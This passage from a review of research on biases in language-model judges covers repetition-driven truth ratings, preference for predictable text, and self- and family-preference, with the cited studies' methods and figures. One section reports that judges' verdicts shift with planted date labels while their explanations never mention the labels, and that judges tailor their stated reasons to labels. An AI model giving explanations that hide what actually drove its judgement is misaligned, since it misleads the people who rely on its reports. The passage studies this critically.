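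One explanation is that the models were imitating people, which Griffin and colleagues call the "parrot" explanation. Text written by people contains traces of how repetition influences them, and a model trained to predict that text reproduces the pattern. A model could do this without misjudging the statement itself. Bouleimen and colleagues encouraged such imitation by telling the models to be social media users, so GPT-5-nano's result could mean that it resists the effect of repetition, or only that it doesn't imitate those users very well. Griffin and colleagues also suggest that being heard often could be part of what "true" means in ordinary use, so a model that has learned this usage would apply the word to repeated claims. They add that the model could instead have picked up a pattern that isn't in its training text.

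Running the same experiment without the role would directly test whether the models were imitating people. The nearest evidence comes from Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026). *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models without giving them a character to play, including the three Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Bouleimen and colleagues used. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version was right. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned the answer in training. Most models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals, but repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Repetition can therefore sway models that have not been told to behave like a person. Role-play may still have affected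 the truth ratings, because choosing between two conflicting tables is a different task.

The models' own behaviour in the first phase could also affect their ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues print a sample conversation in which the repeated statement is that a small number of women have tetrachromatic vision and so see more colours. The model ignores the statement in the first three feeds, reshares it in the last two, and then rates it 5, "possibly true". The two reshares are apparent endorsements, and a model that tends to stay consistent with what it has already written would rate the statement higher because of them. Comparing statements that a model reshared with those it ignored would help to separate this effect from that of repetition.

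A model might also treat repetition as evidence. Five people independently posting a claim is a much stronger reason to believe it than five copies of one tweet. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, argue that repetition does not work like accumulating evidence inside a model. They followed a question in a prompt with many copies of the same asserted answer. Some of the models' answers changed at once, some changed only after many copies, and some never changed. They also prove, for a common type of model under idealised conditions, that the model's internal state approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. Intuitively, a model combines information from earlier text by taking weighted averages, so once the copies make up nearly all of the prompt, another copy hardly changes the average. If the limit favours the model's original answer,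 no amount of repetition will change that answer.

In simpler models, repetition may do little more than make a word easier to copy. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested the Pythia models, a family of open models in different sizes, by stating a wrong capital city in each prompt and then asking for the right one. When the false statement appeared twice, models of every size gave the answer from the prompt 85–97% of the time, and further copies added little. In another test, the statement appeared once but said that the city was *not* the capital. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, was about as likely to answer with that city as it was without the negation. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the negation cut the share of such answers by 42 percentage points. The smallest model was evidently reusing a word from the prompt, regardless of what the sentence said about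 it. Truth ratings are harder to explain as copying, because the statement being rated, such as a tweet about colour vision, does not contain the number that the model gives as its rating. But researchers who count changed answers can easily mistake copying for belief.

All of this concerns repetition within a prompt, where the model can attend to every earlier copy. Repetition in training data changes the model's weights instead and leaves no copies to attend to. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 further on the statements rather than listing them in the prompt, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like reading a statement a few minutes before rating it. A model whose rating of a claim doesn't change when the prompt repeats it may therefore still be overconfident about a claim that appeared often in its training data.

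### Attempts to reduce the bias

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, set out to measure and reduce human-like biases in language models. They list "Familiarity & Fluency (Illusory Truth)" among these biases, but their tests never repeat a statement. They sort 11 kinds of bias into four families and test each family with a single data set. Familiarity belongs to a family about how information is presented, and the test for that family asks a model which of two answers is better, once in each order. A model counts as biased if it picks the answer in the same position both times. GPT-4o-mini did this in 30% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%. Those are serious error rates for an LLM judge, but they measure sensitivity to order, not whether a model judges familiar statements to be truer.

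Huang and colleagues first tried telling the models that order was irrelevant, which made almost no difference. This recalls the weak effect of general warnings on people. They then tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. To find out what to change, they compared the model's activity under two instructions about vivid events that are easy to recall. One said that such events often feel more common than they are, and the other said that ease of recall is not a reliable guide. They took the average difference between the two as a direction in the model's internal activity and subtracted a multiple of it at one layer:

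**h′** = **h** − *α***v**,

where **h** is the original activity, **v** is the direction and *α* sets the strength. At the best settings, the bias score fell by an average of 28.4% across the Llama and Qwen models.

A control experiment suggests that most of the improvement from steering came from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. At *α* = 1.5, subtracting the learned direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.116, and subtracting a random direction lowered it by 0.087. For Qwen, the reductions were 0.117 and 0.100. The difference between the learned and random directions was not statistically significant for either model.

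Steering can also damage a model's other abilities. Qwen lost an average of 10.8 percentage points across 25 other benchmarks. Llama lost nothing on average, but Huang and colleagues ran its benchmarks at *α* = 0.1, a thirtieth of the strength that produced its best bias score. At that weaker setting, the bias score fell by only 0.047.

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned models to give less weight to repetition, which reduced their measure of repetition bias by up to 79.2%. The models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences for some sources over others, even for types of source that were not in the fine-tuning data. The method applies to choices between conflicting facts, and it is unclear whether it would also lower inflated truth ratings like Gemma's.

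## LLM judges that score predictable text higher than people do

Unlike the repetition experiments, three studies from 2024 measured predictability directly and compared LLM judges' scores with people's scores for the same texts. Later papers still cite these studies for the claim that judges favour text they can easily predict. The results are dated, because the judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open models that developers have since replaced.

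Human scores control for text quality, so a judge counts as biased only if its scores depend more on predictability than people's scores do.

### Marks for news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, used SummEval, a public dataset of 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries. Experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether it covers the important content). Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the summaries too, then grouped the summaries by score and calculated each group's average perplexity.

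| Quality | Rated 2 by GPT-4 | Rated 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 2 by experts | Rated 5 by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher marks to more predictable summaries. The gap in fluency scores between more and less predictable summaries was about the same for GPT-4 (1.44) and the experts (1.32), but the gap in coherence scores was 2.81 for GPT-4 and only 0.44 for the experts. Predictability is a reasonable sign that a sentence is well formed, but GPT-4 also seems to have relied on it when judging qualities for which the experts hardly used it.

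GPT-4's coherence scores for summaries even varied with the predictability of the original article, which should have little to do with how coherent the summary is. Articles whose summaries GPT-4 rated 2 had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it rated 5. When experts gave the ratings, the averages were 7.67 and 7.63.

These averages have two weaknesses. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's token probabilities, so the perplexities came from text-davinci-003, the older model that Griffin and colleagues used in their repetition experiment. They therefore measure how predictable the summaries were to a related model, not to GPT-4 itself. The averages also depend on how often each rater uses each score. If GPT-4 gave 2s and 5s more sparingly than the experts did, the summaries it gave those scores would be more extreme, and their average perplexities would differ more, even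 if GPT-4 responded no more strongly to predictability. For coherence, GPT-4 never gave a 1, though the experts sometimes did.

In another test, Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate the summaries without seeing the articles. Relevance depends on what the article says, but the model's relevance ratings still agreed somewhat with the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.18, down from 0.33 with the article). Some feature of the summaries must therefore be a partly valid cue to relevance. It may be predictability, but the test does not show which feature it is.

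### A score for likelihood bias

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided grouping by mark. They calculated two numbers for every text *t*:

LS(*t*) = log P(text | input, task description)

US(*t*) = judge's rating − human rating.

The likelihood score, LS, is the text's log-probability. The unfairness score, US, is the judge's rating minus the human rating, after both sets of ratings are rescaled to the same average and range. It is positive when the judge overrates the text and negative when it underrates it. The bias score is the Spearman rank correlation between LS and US, which compares only the order of the texts on each measure. It is 1 if a likelier text always has a higher US, and 0 if likelihood has no consistent relation to the judge's errors. A judge that gives random marks would also score about 0,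 so a low bias score doesn't mean that a judge is good.

Ohi and colleagues applied this to two tasks. In data-to-text, a system turns structured facts into an English sentence, and people had rated 2,846 such sentences on five criteria. In grammar correction, people had rated 4,221 corrected sentences on two criteria. The LLM judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B. The table gives their bias scores before and after a correction the researchers devised.

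| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text: relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data-to-text: data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Data-to-text: correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Data-to-text: text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Data-to-text: fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
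| Data-to-text: overall | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Grammar correction: grammar | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction: fluency | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Grammar correction: overall | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Before correction, every bias score was positive. In data-to-text tasks, the bias was strongest for relevance and data coverage, which depend on the input, and weaker for fluency and text structure, which depend only on the sentence. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood biases scores less for fluency and text structure because it is closely related to them. GPT-4's ratings of news summaries fit this explanation, but GPT-3.5's highest bias score was for grammar, which also depends only on the sentence.

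GPT-3.5 did not provide likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama-2's for both judges. GPT-3.5's errors followed those likelihoods more closely than Llama-2's own errors did. Unless this is an accident of the two data sets, GPT-3.5 was responding to something predictable to both models, such as conventional phrasing, rather than to text familiar only to GPT-3.5.

Length is another possible explanation. The likelihood score is a total, not an average per token, so longer sentences tend to get lower scores. A judge that scored long sentences too low would appear to have a likelihood bias even if the predictability of each word had no effect on its scores.

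### Correcting the bias with examples

The correction changes which worked examples the judge sees in its prompt. First, the judge rates a set of training texts for which human ratings exist. Ohi and colleagues then rescale LS and US to an average of 0 and a range from −1 to 1, and compute

RS(*t*) = |LS\*(*t*) + US\*(*t*)|,

where the asterisks mark the rescaled values. A likely, overrated text with values of 0.7 and 0.6 gets 1.3. So does an unlikely, underrated one with −0.7 and −0.6. A likely but underrated text with 0.7 and −0.6 gets only 0.1, because it goes against the bias. The eight texts with the highest values go into the prompt as examples, with the human ratings in place of the judge's. The uncorrected judge also saw eight examples, but Ohi and colleagues picked those at random, so the prompts differed only in the choice of examples.

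For data-to-text, the correction almost eliminated Llama-2's overall bias but reduced GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's overall correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and Llama-2's from 0.40 to 0.46, though only GPT-3.5's gain was statistically significant. For grammar correction, the improvements were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

One example, "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham," ranked 541st of 568 test sentences for likelihood. People gave it 85 out of 100 for fluency, while Llama-2 gave it 2.46 out of 5 before the correction and 4.32 after. Llama-2's low initial score had some basis, because the sentence garbles the name of an organisation given in the input as MotorSport Vision. The method treats human ratings as correct, but here they were arguably generous.

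The method also requires human ratings of similar texts, and eight examples take up a lot of space if they are long documents. When ratings are available and the examples are short, the method looks more promising than a general warning, much as specific feedback worked better than warnings on people.

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges without human ratings of quality. They wrote pairs of answers in which the more familiar one is wrong by design, for instance because it gives well-known information when the instruction asked for something slightly different. They showed each of 12 pairs in both orders, for 24 trials. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 11 trials, which is about what guessing would achieve. Llama-3-70B chose correctly in 18 and GPT-4o in 23. The test is small, and Park and colleagues did not measure how probable the answers were, but GPT-4o's result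 suggests that a capable judge can avoid favoring familiar wording when the better answer is clear.

They also built 8,504 training pairs in which the worse answer has an appealing style. Adding these pairs to the training data of a judge based on Llama-3-8B raised its result from 18 to 20. Using them to adjust a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, lowered its result from 22 to 14, though it improved on other kinds of bias.

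### GPT-4's preference for its own answers

A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a bias towards predictable text could also explain self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025; first version 2024) tested this using a data set of 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Each dialogue includes a user's question, the two answers and the user's verdict.

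Eight models whose answers appear in the data served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each judge read the question and two answers labelled A and B, then wrote an explanation and a verdict. The score for A was the probability the judge assigned to the verdict "A" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "A" and "B". The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores, since judges often favour one position.

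Their formula for self-preference is

Bias = P(judge picks own | people pick own) − P(judge picks other | people pick other),

where "own" is the answer the judge wrote, "other" is the competing answer, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first term is how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer. The second is how often it agrees with people who preferred the other one. A score of 0 means equal agreement in both cases, and 1 means that the judge always picks its own answer. GPT-4's counts were:

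| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |

The first term is 1,852/1,960 = 0.9449 and the second is 118/278 = 0.4245, so the bias is 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also had clearly positive scores. The other five were closer to zero, and three of those were negative.

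The score of 0.520 makes GPT-4 look more partial than the counts do. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, or 89.9%, and people picked it in 87.6%. The score is high mainly because GPT-4's answers seldom lost, so a modest number of disagreements makes up a large share of the 278 losses. Suppose the 268 disagreements had been evenly split, with 134 in each direction. GPT-4 would then have picked its own answers exactly as often as people did, but its score would still have been

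(1 − 134/1,960) − (1 − 134/278) = 0.932 − 0.518 = 0.414.

The same arithmetic gives a negative score to an unbiased judge whose own answers usually lose. This may be why some of the weaker models appeared to underrate their own answers. Researchers therefore need other tests to determine whether a judge's self-preference is deserved.

### Comparing judges and people at the same perplexity

To test whether predictability explained the bias, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both answers in each pair under each judge and subtracted one from the other. They then grouped pairs with similar differences and, within each group, compared how often the judge picked answer A with how often people did.

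Suppose people pick answer A 55% of the time when it is much more predictable than the alternative and 45% of the time when it is much less predictable. If the judge's figures are 70% and 30%, people and the judge both favour predictable answers, but the judge does so more strongly. Wataoka and colleagues found this pattern in four of the six open judges: both Vicuna models, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b.

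They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. When perplexity differences were similar, these four judges picked an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. All the judges had lower average perplexity on their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it, and that this may cause self-preference.

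However, Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, or on GPT-3.5, because perplexities were unavailable for both. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models instead and found that these also responded to perplexity more than people did. But the data set has no human verdicts on answers by the Llama models, so the experiment could not show whether those models had a self-preference.

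Even among the open models, the explanation doesn't always fit. Oasst-pythia-12b favoured predictable answers more than people did and found its own answers more predictable, yet its self-preference score was negative. The score may be flawed, but it does not simply rise with the preference for predictable answers.

The bins also don't control for other differences between the answers. In one dialogue, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see physical objects. The user preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favor answers that follow the policies it has learned. If following those policies also makes text more predictable, a judge that favored answers only for following them would produce the same pattern in the bins.

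Newer studies disagree on how much predictability explains LLM judges' self-preference. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that accounting for likelihood reduced judges' measured preference for answers from their own model family by 61%, though they do not interpret this as the share of the preference that likelihood causes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared only the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge and still found self-preference, clearly in programming (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) but barely in health questions (1.03).

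*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample, which comes from fiction. Five judge configurations chose stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, over stories by other models in 87% to 99% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. Reasoning models' stories received only 58% of people's votes. But these stories had higher perplexity under Llama-3.1-70B, one of the judges, meaning that it found them less predictable. Judges can therefore differ sharply from people for reasons other than a preference for predictable text. To isolate the effect of predictability, researchers must either vary it while holding quality fixed or use causal estimation, as some have done for search systems.

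### Answers in different languages

Models learn from far more English than Yoruba, so a bias towards predictable text might explain why judges favour answers in English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026), using exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. For each question, a judge chose between the correct answer in one language and an incorrect answer in another. They instructed the judge to ignore the language. An answer key determines which answer is better, so the test doesn't rely on human ratings.

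A fair judge would be equally accurate whichever language the correct answer was in. When the question was in English, most of the seven judges, which included GPT-5.1, did better if the correct answer was also in English. For questions in other languages, the results varied by judge. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model specialised in multilingual judging, almost always favoured non-English ones.

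An exam answer can have high perplexity only because the model would have worded it differently. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues first asked each judge to answer the question, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the exam's answers in the style of that reply. They computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. They left out questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which make no sense without the options.

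The correlation between the difference in log perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these figures shows that perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. To see what language added, Zhou and colleagues compared two regressions:

preference = *α*₀ + *α*₁ × Δppl

preference = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × Δppl + a separate term for each language,

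where Δppl is the difference in log perplexity. If English answers won only because they were more predictable, the language terms would not improve the fit. They did, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. M-Prometheus-14B shows the remaining bias directly: at the same perplexity difference, it favoured an English answer more when the competing answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

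Some of this remaining bias could come from errors in the perplexity measure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4.1's rewrites by hand, and that mismatches in style could make perplexity look less important than it is. Average surprise per token is also hard to compare between English and rarer languages, because models often split words from rarer languages into more tokens. The figures are therefore better evidence that perplexity doesn't fully explain the bias than of how much it leaves unexplained.

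### Judges' explanations as a test

LLM judges usually explain their verdicts, so a developer who suspects a bias might look for it in the explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by adding irrelevant labels to the prompts. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, the prompt stated, for example, that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts, so any systematic change in the verdicts had to come from the labels.

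Claude 3 Haiku picked the first story 71 percentage points more often when it was labeled new than when it was labeled old. None of its explanations mentioned the date. On the factual questions, the same labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Across all judges and types of label, explanations mentioned the planted information 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for stories. These averages include labels for the writer's gender and ethnicity, which hardly affected the verdicts, so leaving those out of the explanations was appropriate.

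Some judges mentioned the cues more often. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, the writer's education in 76%, and ethnicity in 46%, although the ethnicity label changed its choices by only 3 points. Whether a judge mentions a cue therefore doesn't prove whether the cue affected its choices.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) also examined how explanations change when the verdict stays the same. They attached true, false or meaningless labels to fixed pairs of summaries and found that judges often adapted their reasons to the labels. Making the judge work in a strict order helped. It first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting passages from the source, then had to base its scores on those notes alone, without revising them.

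A judge would probably find it even harder to report that predictability affected its score than that a planted label did. The label is a sentence in the prompt that the judge could quote, but the prompt doesn't include the text's probability. Song, Mahowald and Hu also found that models' answers about grammar match their own probabilities only weakly. A judge that cites clarity or accuracy may still have scored an answer higher because it was predictable, so rewording the answer to see whether the score changes is a better test than asking the judge for its reasons.

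## LLM judges grading their own outputs and those of related models

Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether predictability explained GPT-4's preference for its own answers, and such a preference has at least three other possible explanations. A judge might recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. Its answers might be better. Or it might be unable to identify the right answer, and pick its own wrong answer about as often as it would pick one from any other source. That would look like favouritism if researchers examined only its judgments of its own answers.

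The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the judge prefers answers that are better, no remedy is needed. Rewording an answer could help if the judge relies on recognition or predictability, but not if it is guessing.

### Recognising one's own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B summarise news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail data sets. They showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

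The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, but comparing two models' judgments of the same summaries can still reveal a bias. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own summaries 0.5. If the two models agreed, these probabilities would add up to 1. They add up to 1.2, so at least one model overrates its own summaries, and the sums in the study were also above 1.

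To test whether recognition leads to preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both became more than 90% accurate, and their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their recognition scores. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths, fell on the same line. The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

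Panickssery and colleagues caution that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. The order of the summaries might explain it instead. When they swapped the order, Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%. A judge that always picks the first summary scores exactly 0.5 on both recognition and preference once the two orders are averaged. Fine-tuning that made a judge rely more on the text could therefore move both scores away from 0.5, even if neither affected the other.

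Recognition is also hard to separate from predictability, because a model might identify its own summary by how predictable the wording is.

### Deserved and harmful self-preference

News summaries have no answer key, so a judge that prefers its own may simply be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers instead: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from a test called MMLU) and a set of programming problems (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the researchers could calculate

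deserved share = P(own answer is right | judge picks its own)

harmful rate = P(judge picks its own | own answer is wrong).

A strong model can have a high deserved share and still have a high harmful rate. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Its deserved share is 95/99, or 96%, but its harmful rate is 4/5, or 80%.

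When the largest judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, picked their own answers, they were right about 97% of the time on MATH500 and 81% to 89% of the time on the other two tasks, so self-preference in strong models was mostly justified. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. On both tasks, models that answered more questions correctly also tended to be more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

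The 86% looks less reliable when broken down by opponent. It is an unweighted average over the seven other models: 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five include very small models such as Llama-3.2-1B, which must rarely have solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, so some of the 100% figures are probably based on only a few cases.

A high harmful rate can also occur without favouritism. A model that misinterprets a problem when answering it may do the same when judging it, and will then judge the wrong answer correct, whoever wrote it. A model that can't work out the answer at all may pick at random.

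### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A judge that chose at random would have a harmful rate of 50%. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compare how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

Suppose the right answer to a question is B. A reference model answered B, and the judge answered C. The researchers first show the judge its own answer next to the reference model's and record the probability it gives to its own being better. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, keep the right answer as it was, and ask again. If the judge is merely confused by the question, the two probabilities should be similar. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%,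 so the surplus was

62.0 − 42.7 = 19.3 points.

The other 42.7 points (69% of the original figure) are not evidence of self-preference, because the judge also gave them to other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to the experiments of four earlier papers, including those by Chen et al. and Panickssery et al. The table gives some of the results. For the news summaries in the last row, "wrong" means that GPT-5, acting as a neutral judge, had rated the summary worse than the alternative.

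| Judge and task | Probability given to its own wrong answers | Probability given to other models' wrong answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

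Across all the experiments, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The paper's best-known figure, 89.6%, is described inconsistently. In the abstract it refers to the results that stay significant, but in the introduction it is the share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The results support the introduction. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, for example, the baseline removes 69% of the measured self-preference. The average reduction across the 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding news summaries, is 89.6%, which leaves a surplus of 10.4%.

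That average is a poor guide to any particular judge. It gives small and large models equal weight, and some of the reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Llama-3.2-3B's reduction on MMLU, for example, was 167%. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B still had surpluses of around 20 points on MMLU. Guessing thus explains most of the apparent bias in small judges but leaves a substantial part unexplained in some large ones. Qwen2.5-72B also had a 20-point surplus on MATH500, but this is the least certain of these surpluses because it comes from only 20 wrong answers.

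A surplus could also arise because the judge still accepts its own wrong answer as correct, while the third model's answer is wrong in a different way. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison using only answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's through different reasoning. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the surplus was still 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B. These judges seem to have favored something about their own text besides its conclusion.

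GPT-4's negative surplus on news summaries is harder to interpret because the substitute summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-5 had rated these summaries worse than the alternative, but they may still have been better than GPT-4's. The result weakens the earlier evidence that GPT-4 favours itself, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

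Roytburg and colleagues' baseline controls for guessing but cannot separate recognition from predictability. A judge probably finds its own wrong answers both easier to recognise and more predictable than another model's.

### Preference within a model family

Awuni and colleagues measured predictability directly. They tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, meaning models that the same developer trained in similar ways. No judge saw its own outputs. The four families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts there were six pairs of families to compare, and a judge from every family assessed each pair in both orders, for a total of

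194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements.

An answer got one point if the judge picked it in both orders and usually half a point if the judge's pick changed with the order. Each judge's support for a family is the average number of points it gave that family's answers.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers mixes family bias with differences in answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks unbiased, but Qwen's answers were also the best overall and Yi's the worst. Even an unbiased Qwen judge would support Qwen's answers more than the others and so look biased. Yi's weak answers hide a bias in the Yi judge.

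Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers the same and change the judge. They compare the support Qwen's answers get from the Qwen judge with the support the same answers get from the other three judges, so the quality of the answers affects both levels of support equally.

| Family | Own judge's support for this family | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
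|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Llama's corrected figure differs slightly from the result of the subtraction because of rounding. The obvious measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, estimated from all the judges' verdicts. After the correction, every family's judge favoured its own family, by an average of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

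The correction removes differences in overall quality between families, but a judge could still be better at spotting the prompts on which its own family did well. To check this, two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model left the family preference almost unchanged. However, the two people agreed only moderately, on 266 pairs, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

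Predictability was closely related to the preference. Judges gave the tokens of answers from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families. These correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about one half and one quarter. In a regression that controlled for quality, length and style, belonging to the judge's family had a coefficient of 0.299, which multiplies the odds of support by 1.35. Adding the difference in log-probability lowered the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, a factor of 1.12. The family effect was still statistically significant.

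Awuni and colleagues don't treat the reduction as causal, partly because adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Related models may also have learned from similar data, which could make their answers more predictable to one another and closer to what each rates highly. Controlling for log-probability could then remove much of the estimated family effect even if log-probability caused none of it. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

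The size of the 6.7-point preference also depends on how the researchers treated unstable verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for Gemma. Gemma must often have chosen by position, because ordinary inconsistency can't produce a rate that high. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half.

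Pairs where the winner changed count as ties, so they can't show a family preference even if one exists. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the preference was 21.1 points. That isn't a better estimate, because these pairs are a selected group with many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma.

### Predictability against recognition

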